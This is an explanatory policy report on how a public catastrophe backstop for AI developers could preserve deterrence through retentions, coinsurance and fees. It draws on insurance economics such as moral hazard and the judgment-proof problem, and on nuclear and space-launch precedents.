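# Keeping AI Developers Exposed to Loss Under a Public Catastrophe Backstop: Deductibles, Coinsurance and Clawbacks

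## What is a public AI backstop, and why could it make developers less careful?

A public backstop is a government's advance commitment to pay catastrophic losses above a stated level. The United States has one for nuclear accidents and another for terrorism, two risks whose largest losses private insurers would not carry alone. Since 2024 several researchers have proposed a backstop for artificial intelligence. It would pay for harm to the public too large for the AI developer or its insurers to cover, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack planned with a model's help. As of December 2026 no such programme exists.

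Supporters of a backstop want victims to receive compensation, and they want businesses and insurers to know the limit of their own losses. But a company has less reason to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for, so designers of backstops try to leave some of the loss with the developer, its managers and its owners. The question throughout this report is whether that share would be large enough to change what a developer does, especially how fast it scales (trains larger models and puts them to wider use).

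### The layers, and one dollar of loss

A catastrophe programme has several payers, each of which starts paying where the previous one stops. The developer pays the first part of any loss, called the retention or deductible. Private insurance, for which the developer has paid a premium, covers the next part. An industry pool pays after that, often with money from a retrospective assessment, which is a charge on every firm in the industry after one of them has caused a large loss. The state pays the rest. The size of loss at which it starts paying is called the attachment point.

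Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, draw a tower of this kind for the most capable AI models and call its proportions illustrative. The sizes below are also illustrative and assume a loss of $50 billion and an industry of five equal developers.

| Layer | Losses it covers | Its part of a $50 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's retention | The first $100 million | $0.1 billion |
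| Private insurance | $100 million to $500 million | $0.4 billion |
| Industry pool | $500 million to $20 billion | $19.5 billion |
| State | Everything above $20 billion | $30 billion |

Suppose an AI agent gets out of control and shuts down hospitals across the country, and its developer owes them compensation. The developer pays the first $100 million. Its insurer pays the next layer, and the developer bears a cost later, when the insurer raises its premium or declines to renew. Each dollar in the pool's layer costs the developer 20 cents and its four rivals a combined 80 cents. The Treasury pays everything above $20 billion, and the firm pays none of that unless the programme has a separate way of charging the developer.

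All this assumes that the developer owes the hospital the dollar. Indemnification is a promise to pay another party's liabilities, so if a court finds no liability, there is nothing to indemnify. The law on who is liable for harm caused by AI is unsettled. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent, partly because both the developer and the customer who deploys a model shape its behaviour. Designers of backstops usually want to settle this by statute. They often combine strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness, with a rule that channels all claims to a single party, such as the developer.

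Private insurers cannot cover the whole range of possible losses. Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private capacity without exceeding it, and regard anything much larger as close to uninsurable. Insurers currently offer far less cover than that. Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026) that OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover and that specialist AI policies stop at $50 million per customer. He adds that more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies.

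Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They stay solvent because their customers' losses mostly happen at different times, and AI losses might not. By Trout and colleagues' count, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once.

### Moral hazard, care and activity

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. For example, a safeguard might cost $10 million a year and lower the yearly chance of the $50 billion loss by one in a thousand. It would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year, so a developer that had to pay for the whole loss would buy it. Under the programme in the table, a developer that pays only the retention would save $100,000 a year. If it also had to pay its share of the pool's bill, which is one fifth, or $3.9 billion, it would save $4 million,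 still less than the safeguard costs. A well-informed insurer could close part of the gap by cutting the premium for firms that install the safeguard. Reputation, regulators and the staff's own fear of disaster also give developers some reason to take care, but this calculation doesn't include them.

The same gap can exist without a backstop. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay damages in full, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. A loss of $50 billion would wipe out a company worth $30 billion, so the prospect of a $500 billion loss deters it no further. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls the AI version of this problem extreme, since few if any parties would be left to hold to account after an existential catastrophe. A backstop can therefore remove only the deterrent effect of losses between the sum a developer would pay under the programme and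 the sum it could have paid without one.

Economists also distinguish care, which is how safely someone does something, from activity level, which is how much of it they do. A motorist takes care by driving slowly and lowers her activity level by driving less. For an AI developer, care includes testing a model, containing it and guarding it against theft. Activity level covers how many models the firm trains, how large they are and how widely it releases them, so scaling is mainly a choice of activity level.

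The distinction matters because a programme can require more care and still lead to more activity. Some supporters want that result. The CSIS paper presents insurance as a way to speed up AI adoption, and Trout and colleagues note that electric utilities would not invest in nuclear power until insurance had limited their risk. Someone worried mainly about the pace of development could approve of every safety condition in such a programme and still oppose the programme as a whole.

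### The proposals

Cristian Trout's 2024 paper proposes the most unusual scheme. Every developer that trains a model above a certain amount of effective compute (the number of calculations in the training run, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) would have to pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would indemnify it in return.

The fee is meant to track the risk, so someone must first estimate that risk. Trout would have the government survey experts, including the developers, regularly, perhaps every year. Respondents might estimate how likely a given disaster is within a given time for a model trained with a given amount of compute. To encourage honest answers, he relies on a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, under which respondents are paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Answering honestly is then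 a respondent's best strategy, provided she expects most of the others to be honest. Developers have a motive to understate the danger, so the government could leave out a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. Part of the revenue would go back to the industry as matching funds for safety research.

This design charges the developer before any disaster happens. Trout says the fee turns large, uncertain costs after a disaster into manageable, certain ones beforehand, and accepts that it could equally be called a Pigouvian tax, a charge for the harm that an activity threatens to others. This is an advantage for the very worst outcomes, because a government can collect a fee today whether or not anyone will be solvent, or alive, after the disaster.

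The estimates are the weak point. Trout complains that US regulators set the nuclear indemnity fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by fixed numbers, so an operator could do nothing to lower it after the design stage. A fee based on compute alone would have the same fault, because a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by making a model of the same size safer. For the fee to reward care, the experts would have to know a good deal about each firm's safeguards. Even a fee based on compute alone would bear directly on scaling, though, which most devices in this field do not.

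*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) stays closer to existing programmes. It proposes mandatory private liability insurance for developers of frontier models, a risk pool run by the industry, and federally backed reinsurance for the rarest and largest losses. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers, so public money would reach victims through the insurance companies, and any pressure on the developer would come through its premium. Trout had rejected reinsurance because he wanted the government to act on the developer's incentives directly. Unlike the pool in the table, Stetler's absorbs recurring, non-catastrophic losses, so it gives developers much less reason to watch one another than if they expected to split a $20 billion bill.

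Later work gives mutual supervision a larger role. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for an insurance mandate that would lead frontier developers to form either an industry mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or a joint underwriting association. Either body would centralise safety research as well as pay claims. Trout and colleagues take up the mutual in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, and place a government backstop above the private layers. They suggest that the state could ask for security measures, transparency and premium contributions in exchange for the backstop. The state could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce.

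Their preferred model is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on nuclear accidents, under which insurers and then the whole industry pay before the government does. They are less enthusiastic about the federal terrorism insurance programme, which brought insurers back into the market after the September 11, 2001 attacks. They describe it as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

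Allen's proposal, in the CSIS paper, also follows the nuclear model. He gives rough sizes of $500 million for the private retention and the low tens of billions for an industry pool, with federal money above both. His main additions are two conditions. The first is that Congress should define the trigger before any disaster, by specifying what kind of model failure counts, how large the combined losses must be, and which official certifies the event. He cites the pharmaceutical company Merck, whose dispute with its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an "act of war" involved about $1.4 billion and ended only in January 2024. The second is that Congress should wait for better data, because a backstop created before an AI incident database exists would be "authorized in the dark."

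Allen cites two specialists in insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who doubt that a backstop is necessary because they expect a private market for AI insurance to develop as the market for cyber insurance did. He replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That is true of public spending, but a guarantee can affect how much risk a company takes and how cheaply it borrows even in years when nobody claims on it.

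The people behind these proposals have interests in the outcome. Trout wrote his 2024 paper as an independent researcher and now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He is the corresponding author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose 37 authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim in it. Any insurer gains if the state takes the losses above its own layer. Allen's paper discloses funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers of AI systems, and licensing them is one of his four recommendations. A Fathom author also appears on the AIUC report, from which Allen takes his layer sizes, so the two 2026 proposals are not independent of each other. Still, both recommend a structure that makes the industry pay first, rather than the terrorism model, which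 would be more generous to insurers.

### The backstop nobody designed

A government may end up paying for a disaster even if it never promised to. Trout says governments cannot credibly commit to refusing relief to victims or to letting a company fail when much of the economy depends on it. Trout and colleagues call the government society's "*de facto* insurer of last resort." If they are right, AI developers already have a backstop, without paying a fee or accepting safety conditions for it.

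This argument does not distinguish between two kinds of rescue that affect a developer differently. Relief helps the victims, but the developer still owes whatever the courts award, and its shareholders can still lose everything. Only a rescue of the company itself protects the shareholders. Trout and colleagues give some reason to expect such a rescue. They cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT launched in 2022. But a government could keep an important AI service running under new owners and let the old ones lose their money.

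Their main historical example is also an imperfect match. After September 11, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the federal government stepped in. Because the airlines and builders were not responsible for the attack, it would be harder for a government to defend rescuing a developer whose own model had caused the damage.

A backstop's effect on how careful developers are therefore depends on how likely the state would be to rescue them without one. Any promise weakens a developer's reason to be careful if the state would otherwise refuse to help. If the state would pay anyway, a written programme could strengthen that reason, because the state can charge for its promise, attach conditions and fix in advance how much of the loss the developer must bear. But a written promise also removes doubt. A developer that puts the chance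 of a rescue at 30% is still careful partly because it sees a 70% chance of getting no help. Once the rescue is certain, the fees and the developer's share of the losses have to provide that incentive instead.

### Shields, indemnities and the politics of late 2026

The debate in Washington has mostly been about liability shields rather than indemnification. A shield takes away victims' claims, so the victims bear the loss, while indemnification leaves the claims intact and has someone else pay them. But if the government pays every claim without charging the developer or imposing conditions, the developer loses no more than it would under a shield.

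Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has repeatedly rejected a liability shield for AI companies. On September 15, 2026, he told a House committee that the government should not give them "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The companies' requests were more mixed than that. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, which Bracken says would take nothing away from victims.

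A week later Bessent went further, and Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him as refusing to tell the companies that "the government's going to take responsibility." Taken literally, that also rules out indemnification, although he was discussing a shield, which differs from a programme with fees and retentions. Trout thinks no government can keep to this kind of refusal after a disaster.

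The administration prefers to rely on existing liability law over new rules. The legal experts whom Eastland consulted doubt that existing law is strong enough, and several members of Congress want to add to it:

- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.
- On October 7 Representative Lori Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
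- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported on December 4. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

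None of these is law. In November, the White House's AI task force moved in the opposite direction, advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report serious incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent. The advice concerns enforcement by agencies and does not affect victims' lawsuits.

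A backstop currently has little political support. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) ranks a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme highest for its capacity to absorb extreme losses but lowest for its near-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced the government and insurers to act. But Congress can act before a disaster. It passed the Price-Anderson Act before the country had had a commercial reactor accident, because insurers would not cover nuclear plants without government backing and utilities would not build them uninsured. If Congress makes AI developers liable for catastrophic harm and insurers keep excluding it, developers will have a similar case for a backstop.

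## How much of a catastrophe does a developer pay for, with and without a backstop?

Even without a backstop, a judgment-proof developer would not pay for the largest losses in full. How much deterrence a backstop removes therefore depends on what the developer is worth as well as the programme's terms.

Write L for the loss that the developer legally owes, and A for its loss-absorbing value, which is the most that the company and its owners can lose before the firm is worth nothing. Without a backstop the developer pays the smaller of the two:

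min(L, A)

A backstop adds two terms. R is the retention, and *a* is the coinsurance share, a fixed percentage of the loss above the retention. When L is larger than R, the developer pays:

min(R + *a*(L − R), A)

For instance, with a retention of $1 billion and a share of 10%, a $50 billion loss would cost the developer $1 billion plus 10% of the remaining $49 billion, or $5.9 billion. If both terms are zero, the state covers the whole loss. If the retention is as large as A, the developer has the same exposure as it would with no programme. The formula counts only what the developer pays towards its own loss, not premiums, fees or assessments for an industry pool.

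### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer worth $200 billion must compensate everyone it harms. Each year it could cause a disaster of any of three sizes.

| Loss | Chance per year | Average cost to society per year | Average cost to the developer per year, without a backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $50 billion | 0.4% | $200 million | $200 million |
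| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1,000 million | $200 million |
| All three | | $1,220 million | $420 million |

Without a backstop, the developer expects to pay for about a third of the harm it causes. It would pay the two smaller losses in full, so the whole shortfall of $800 million a year comes from the trillion-dollar disaster, in which the owners lose $200 billion and other people bear the remaining $800 billion. If a free backstop covered every loss from the first dollar, the developer would expect to pay nothing. That would remove $420 million a year of deterrence, which is a lot, but the developer would not have paid the other $800 million even without the backstop.

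Suppose a safety measure would halve the chance of the trillion-dollar loss, from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would save society an average of $500 million a year, but it would save the uncovered developer only $100 million and a fully covered developer nothing. If the measure costs $300 million a year, it is worth buying for society, but the developer will refuse it with or without a backstop. The backstop changes the developer's decision only if the measure costs less than $100 million a year.

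The developer may also spend its safety budget on the wrong risks. Halving the chance of the $50 billion loss would also save the developer $100 million a year, although society would gain only $100 million from it. The developer has no financial reason to work on the trillion-dollar risk first, even though reducing it does five times as much good.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) models this shortfall formally. An injurer chooses a level of care, x, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible, where L is the loss. An injurer who cares only about average outcomes, and whose assets, A, are smaller than the loss, minimises x + p(x)A instead, and so takes too little care. Shavell proved that under strict liability an injurer with very few assets takes no care at all, and that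 beyond a certain point care rises with assets.

Limited assets also distort the activity level. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the AI developer is considering a new model that would create all three risks in the table and that, before any accidents, is worth $1 billion a year to the firm and to society alike. The developer goes ahead because it expects to gain $580 million after paying its share of the harm, even though the model has an expected net loss to society of $220 million. A free backstop would raise the developer's expected gain to $1 billion, but the developer would build the model even without one.

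The developer has no reason to buy insurance that covers the whole risk. Fair premiums for all three losses would cost $1,220 million a year but relieve the developer of only $420 million in expected payments. The other $800 million would protect victims. Shavell proved that an injurer who is indifferent to risk, and whose assets fall short of the loss, buys no cover. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, reach a similar result for cautious people. In their simplest model, a buyer switches from full insurance to none once the possible loss is large enough, because bankruptcy offers the same protection free.

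Compulsory insurance controls how much activity a firm undertakes better than how much care it takes. A firm that must buy full cover at a fair price pays for the average harm in advance, so it builds only what is worth building. Shavell found that the firm takes the right amount of care if its premium reflects its precautions, but takes none if the insurer cannot observe them. He imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover. Training its operators better would not lower its premium, so it might skip the training to save money, whereas without insurance it would at least have had its own $200 million at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about when insurance requirements help and when they weaken the incentive to reduce risk.

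A free backstop with no conditions combines the two bad cases, since the developer pays neither in advance nor afterwards. A backstop with an accurate fee could do better than no backstop. If the state charged the hypothetical developer $1,220 million a year and cut the fee to $720 million once the developer adopted the safety measure, the developer would save $500 million, which equals the measure's value to society. Trout's compulsory fee aims at this result, but achieving it depends on good enough risk estimates.

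There are other ways to attack the problem without a backstop, and each has a serious gap:

- **A minimum level of assets.** A rule that only firms worth $1 trillion may train dangerous models would exclude the developer in the example, although it could easily afford $1,220 million a year. Shavell objects to asset requirements for this reason: they shut out firms that could pay for the average harm but not for the worst case.
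- **Safety regulation.** A regulator can simply order the developer to adopt the measure, provided the regulator knows about it. But a firm that obeys every rule still does not pay for the remaining harm, so it has too strong an incentive to expand.
- **Punitive damages.** The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add them to smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones. To make up the missing $800 million a year through the $1 billion loss, which has a 2% chance, a court would have to add $40 billion to the award. Trout objects that such correlations may be hard to find and that courts' estimates of them would send developers a noisy signal. In the example, a measure that affected only the trillion-dollar risk would gain nothing from the extra damages.

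### Why insurers leave part of a loss with the customer

Retentions and coinsurance come from a different line of research, on customers who could pay for their losses but would rather not bear the risk. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that a cautious buyer's best policy often has a deductible, though his reason had little to do with encouraging the buyer to prevent losses. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) points out that Arrow's deductible can arise merely because the insurer charges more than the average claim, which makes it sensible to insure only large losses.

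Mark Pauly made the argument from behaviour in a 1968 comment on Arrow's article, reprinted as *The economics of moral hazard* (2010). He wrote that a patient with full cover demands treatment as though it were free, but pays for everyone's extra treatment through her premium, so she may prefer not to buy full cover. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from a University of Pennsylvania health economics institute, quotes Pauly's view that the extra demand comes from "rational economic behavior" and involves no "moral perfidy". It also quotes Arrow's reply, which accepted that full insurance is no longer best when insurance changes what people do.

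Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) treats insurers that can observe how much care a customer takes separately from those that cannot. His 1986 paper restates the result for insurers that cannot observe care. It finds that risk-averse customers who buy insurance buy less than full cover, and that they generally still do not take the right amount of care. With full cover they would have no reason to avoid the accident, as Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) also observe, and the insurer would have to charge for their carelessness. Partial cover is therefore a compromise in which customers accept some risk so that they have a reason to be careful.

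Holmstrom argued that the customer's share of a loss should depend on how strongly the outcome suggests a lack of care. If care affects the chance of an accident but not its size, a large accident is no better evidence of carelessness than a small one, so the customer should lose the same amount in both. Holmstrom proved that a plain deductible is then enough if the insurer is indifferent to risk.

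Parra and Winter describe the opposite extreme, in which precautions limit the damage but do not prevent the accident. The best contract then covers small losses in full and leaves the customer with part of the large ones. An AI developer can take both kinds of precaution. Testing a model before release mainly lowers the chance of an incident, while the ability to shut down every running copy within minutes mainly limits its size. Under a retention alone, a developer that has paid its full retention gains nothing by stopping a $2 billion incident from becoming a $50 billion one. This is the main theoretical argument for adding coinsurance.

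Holmstrom also proved that any information about care, however imprecise, can improve a contract if it adds to what the insurer can learn from the loss alone. Better information lets the insurer reward care while leaving less risk with the customer. This matters more for catastrophes, because a state that waited for losses might learn nothing about a developer for decades. However, the theorem does not account for the cost of collecting the information, and Holmstrom says that it does not measure how valuable the information would be.

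### How a frontier developer differs from the model

The theory of partial cover assumes that the customer is averse to risk. Holmstrom makes this assumption explicit, because an insurer can avoid moral hazard by leaving the entire loss with a customer who is indifferent to risk. Firms are usually closer to indifferent, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, and shareholders who own small stakes in many companies can tolerate a disaster at one of them. If a large AI developer is like this, the usual case for protecting it from risk is weak, and it should bear each loss up to A, the most it can pay. The case for public money above A is that it would compensate victims for losses the developer could not cover.

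In Holmstrom's model the two parties also agree on the probabilities, and in Shavell's the injurer knows how much each precaution lowers the chance of an accident. Nobody has such figures for AI catastrophes. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of the trillion-dollar loss is 0.01%, a tenth of the true figure, it will value the safety measure at $10 million a year instead of $100 million. A larger retention or coinsurance share cannot correct this mistake, because the developer multiplies whatever it might have to pay by its own estimate of the risk. Such mistakes may be common, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed companies. A fee charged in advance avoids the problem because the amount depends on the state's estimate of the risk.

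These models also assume that one person chooses the precautions, owns the assets and pays for the damage. At a company, managers choose the precautions while shareholders pay for the damage, and the managers may care more about this year's results or a rival's next release. Several companies may also share the blame. Parra and Winter explain that strict liability cannot make each of them face the full cost of an accident, because there is only one set of damages to divide. If a court split the $50 billion loss equally between the developer and a customer who had deployed the AI model, the developer's average cost from that risk would fall from $200 million to $100 million a year. Splitting the trillion-dollar loss equally would not reduce the developer's cost, because half of it would still exceed the firm's value.

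A company that harms its own customers still loses business, whatever the courts do, and a backstop would not restore it. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that this market pressure is weaker when the victims are outsiders, as most victims of an AI catastrophe would be.

### Negligence and strict liability

The example so far assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence, because taking enough care removes the developer's liability, while under strict liability taking care only makes an accident less likely.

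Suppose the safety measure costs $150 million a year and saves society $500 million, so a well-informed court would require it. Under strict liability, adopting the measure lowers the developer's expected payment for the trillion-dollar loss from $200 million to $100 million, too small a saving to justify the cost. Under negligence, the payment falls from $200 million to zero, so the developer adopts the measure. If the measure cost $300 million, the developer would refuse under either rule. To accept, it would have to be worth just over $300 billion under negligence, or more than $600 billion under strict liability.

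This advantage depends on Shavell's assumption that a careless injurer pays for every accident. It would disappear if the court could tell which accidents proper care would have prevented and made the developer pay only for those. The measure prevents half of the trillion-dollar disasters, so adopting it would save the developer $100 million, the same as under strict liability. The advantage also depends on the court knowing what care to require, and for a new kind of AI model there may be no accepted standard.

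Another objection is that precautions can cost money, whereas Shavell treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce the money available to victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence does. The economist Randolph Beard identified a related effect. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, any money it had spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims, so safety is cheaper for the firm's owners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that this effect shrinks as accidents become rarer. In the example, with a 0.1% chance of the trillion-dollar loss, the victims' expected share of the measure's $150 million cost is at most about $150,000.

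Negligence is much worse than strict liability at limiting the developer's activity level. After adopting the measure, the developer still causes an average of $720 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $320 million of that. Under negligence, if it also takes the required care against the two smaller losses, it expects to pay nothing, however many models it trains.

The choice of liability rule therefore determines which kind of deterrence a backstop can weaken. Under negligence, full cover would remove the developer's reason to meet the legal standard. It would not lower the cost of expansion for a careful developer, which already owed nothing, or compensate that developer's victims, who would have no claim. Under strict liability, those victims would have a claim and the developer would pay something for expanding. Full cover would remove that cost as well as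 the developer's reason to take care.

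## How large should the developer's own share of the first losses be?

The developer pays for all harm up to the retention, as it would without a backstop, and for nothing above it unless the programme also has coinsurance. Lawmakers could set the retention by how likely losses of each size are, by how much cover private insurers will sell, or by how much the developer can afford to lose. For the $200 billion developer in the earlier example, these approaches could give a retention anywhere from $500 million to $200 billion.

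| Retention | Part of the firm's worth | Developer's expected payment per year | Compared with no backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.25% | $12.5 million | 3% |
| $15 billion | 7.5% | $95 million | 23% |
| $50 billion | 25% | $270 million | 64% |
| $100 billion | 50% | $320 million | 76% |
| $200 billion | 100% | $420 million | 100% |

With a $15 billion retention, for instance, the developer pays all of the $1 billion loss, which costs it an average of $20 million a year. It also pays the first $15 billion of either of the two larger losses. The combined chance of those two losses is 0.5% a year, which adds an average of $75 million to the annual cost.

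The first increases in the retention add the most deterrence. Each extra $1 billion adds $5 million a year to the firm's expected payment when the retention is between $1 billion and $50 billion, but only $1 million a year above that, because only the trillion-dollar disaster would cause losses that large. On these numbers, a retention equal to a quarter of the firm's worth preserves almost two-thirds of the deterrence.

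That average hides a large difference between risks. The next table gives the developer's yearly saving from halving the chance of each disaster.

| Retention | $1 billion loss | $50 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $5 million | $1 million | $0.25 million |
| $15 billion | $10 million | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $100 million | $50 million |
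| $200 billion | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Benefit to society | $10 million | $100 million | $500 million |

With the smallest retention, the developer gains 20 times as much from working to prevent the smallest disaster as from working to prevent the largest, whereas society gains 50 times as much from work on the largest. A low retention therefore weakens the developer's incentive and directs it toward frequent, modest accidents.

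### After the developer has paid its retention

Suppose the retention is $15 billion and a runaway agent has already done $20 billion of damage. The developer could stop the agent by suspending its service for a week, at a cost of $500 million in lost sales. If the developer waits, the damage will reach $50 billion. Suspending the service would save other people $30 billion, but the developer would owe $15 billion either way. Without a backstop, it would owe the extra $30 billion and would suspend the service at once. With one, it might still do so because of regulators, criminal law or concern for its reputation.

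The same problem affects planning. A containment system that limited losses from the trillion-dollar disaster to $50 billion would save society an average of $950 million a year. An uncovered developer would save $150 million a year, and one with a $15 billion retention would save nothing.

Without a backstop, a developer worth $200 billion has reason to care about further damage until its losses reach that amount. With a backstop that starts above a $15 billion retention, it stops caring at $15 billion. A larger retention raises that point, but no flat amount can make the developer care about every further dollar of damage.

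The programme must also define what counts as a single loss. If one defect in a model causes 100 separate accidents costing $500 million each, the developer pays the full $50 billion when a $500 million retention applies to each accident, but only $500 million when all 100 count as one event. Ordinary liability policies raise the same issue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits but counts as one claim against the policy's limit. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider specifying in their AI policies what ties losses together into one event. Under a backstop, developers would have a strong interest in a broad definition of an event.

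### Sizing by the likely loss: rocket launches

For commercial space launches, the United States sizes the first layer by the expected danger of the licensed activity. Under a scheme Congress set up in 1988, a launch company must buy insurance, or prove that it can pay, for harm to the public up to the "maximum probable loss". The Federal Aviation Administration calculates this figure by counting losses to the public that have at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The law caps the required amount at $500 million, or at the most insurers will sell at a reasonable price if that is less.

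Above the required insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1988 dollars, if Congress appropriates the money. The company is again responsible for any loss beyond that. Congress made the government's promise temporary but has repeatedly renewed it.

This approach ties the requirement to the hazard rather than the size of the company. A large rocket that passes near a city needs more cover than a small one over open ocean, whoever launches it. An AI equivalent would require more cover from a developer that trained a more dangerous model, so it would directly affect scaling.

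But the method needs a credible estimate of how likely each loss is. For a rocket launch, engineers can work out where debris would fall and how many people live there, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI model. A regulator that counted only losses with at least a 0.3% yearly chance would set the example developer's retention at $50 billion if it put the chance of the $50 billion loss at 0.4%, but at $1 billion if it put that chance at 0.1%. Experts could easily disagree by that much. The one-in-ten-million standard for rockets would remove this sensitivity, but only by including the trillion-dollar loss, which is five times what the firm is worth.

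Gabriel Weil suggested a related rule in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A licensing agency would estimate the worst harm a system could do and require that much liability cover. The developer could release the system if it found cover it could afford. The agency would have to judge only how bad the worst case was, leaving the insurer to judge how likely it was. For the worst AI disasters, though, no insurer could sell enough cover.

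### Sizing by the insurance market: nuclear power

The US based the first layer of nuclear accident cover on what insurers would sell, which in 1957 was $60 million per plant, and the government promised another $500 million on top. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the Price-Anderson Act as capping liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

The private layer is now $500 million per site. If an accident at any reactor causes losses above that, every reactor's owner must contribute. Each owner must pay up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus a possible 5% surcharge, but no more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year. With roughly 95 reactors taking part, this industry layer comes to about $15 billion before the surcharge. Trout and colleagues put it at about $13 billion, a figure that predates the Nuclear Regulatory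 Commission's 2023 inflation adjustment.

The government no longer provides its original layer of cover for large commercial reactors. In 1975 Congress added the charge on reactor owners, at $5 million per reactor, and let it replace the federal indemnity as more reactors opened and private cover grew. By 1982 about 80 reactors could contribute $400 million and insurers another $160 million. Together these matched the original $560 million, and the federal indemnity ended. Today an owner's liability stops at the top of the industry pool. If an accident costs more, the Act commits Congress to review it and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public. This is a looser commitment than the guaranteed government layer in many proposals for AI.

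The history of nuclear power suggests that a backstop can shrink as an industry grows. Trout recommends shrinking the backstop for AI too, either by giving the programme an expiry date or by making developers take on more of the risk over time. However, there are only a few frontier AI developers to share the cost, while nuclear power had dozens of owners.

Price-Anderson is a weaker precedent for the size of a retention than it first appears, because the plant's owner buys insurance for the first layer, which the CSIS paper calls a "private retention". The owner pays a premium and a contribution to the pool, and the contribution is the same whether the accident happened at its plant or at a competitor's. Owners have other strong reasons to avoid an accident, including the loss of the plant, and their insurer also supervises them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, American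 Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what the inspectors find.

Other countries have let public money start paying at much lower losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the layers under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million at the national level and €300 million from participating states together. An accident costing a few billion euros would exhaust all three layers, while in the United States the industry would still be paying.

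Trout estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that private insurers could offer an AI developer up to about $20 billion of cover. He found that the largest single liability and property policies in any industry reach the low billions of dollars, and that a company combining several might have cover in the low tens of billions. Weil gave a lower estimate of around $10 billion on the AXRP podcast. He proposed that courts start with a low figure and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more cover.

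AI developers cannot buy nearly that much cover now. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover if the law required developers to buy it, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects that they would not offer much more than $500 million. On the example's numbers, a fair premium for the first $500 million would be $12.5 million, or 2.5%, so the quoted prices include a large charge for uncertainty. For comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout.

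Insurance capacity helps show where public money may have to begin, since someone must pay the losses that insurers refuse, but it is a poor guide to how much the developer should bear. Insurers offer little cover partly because they cannot observe the developer's operations as the developer can, which is a reason to leave more of the loss with the developer.

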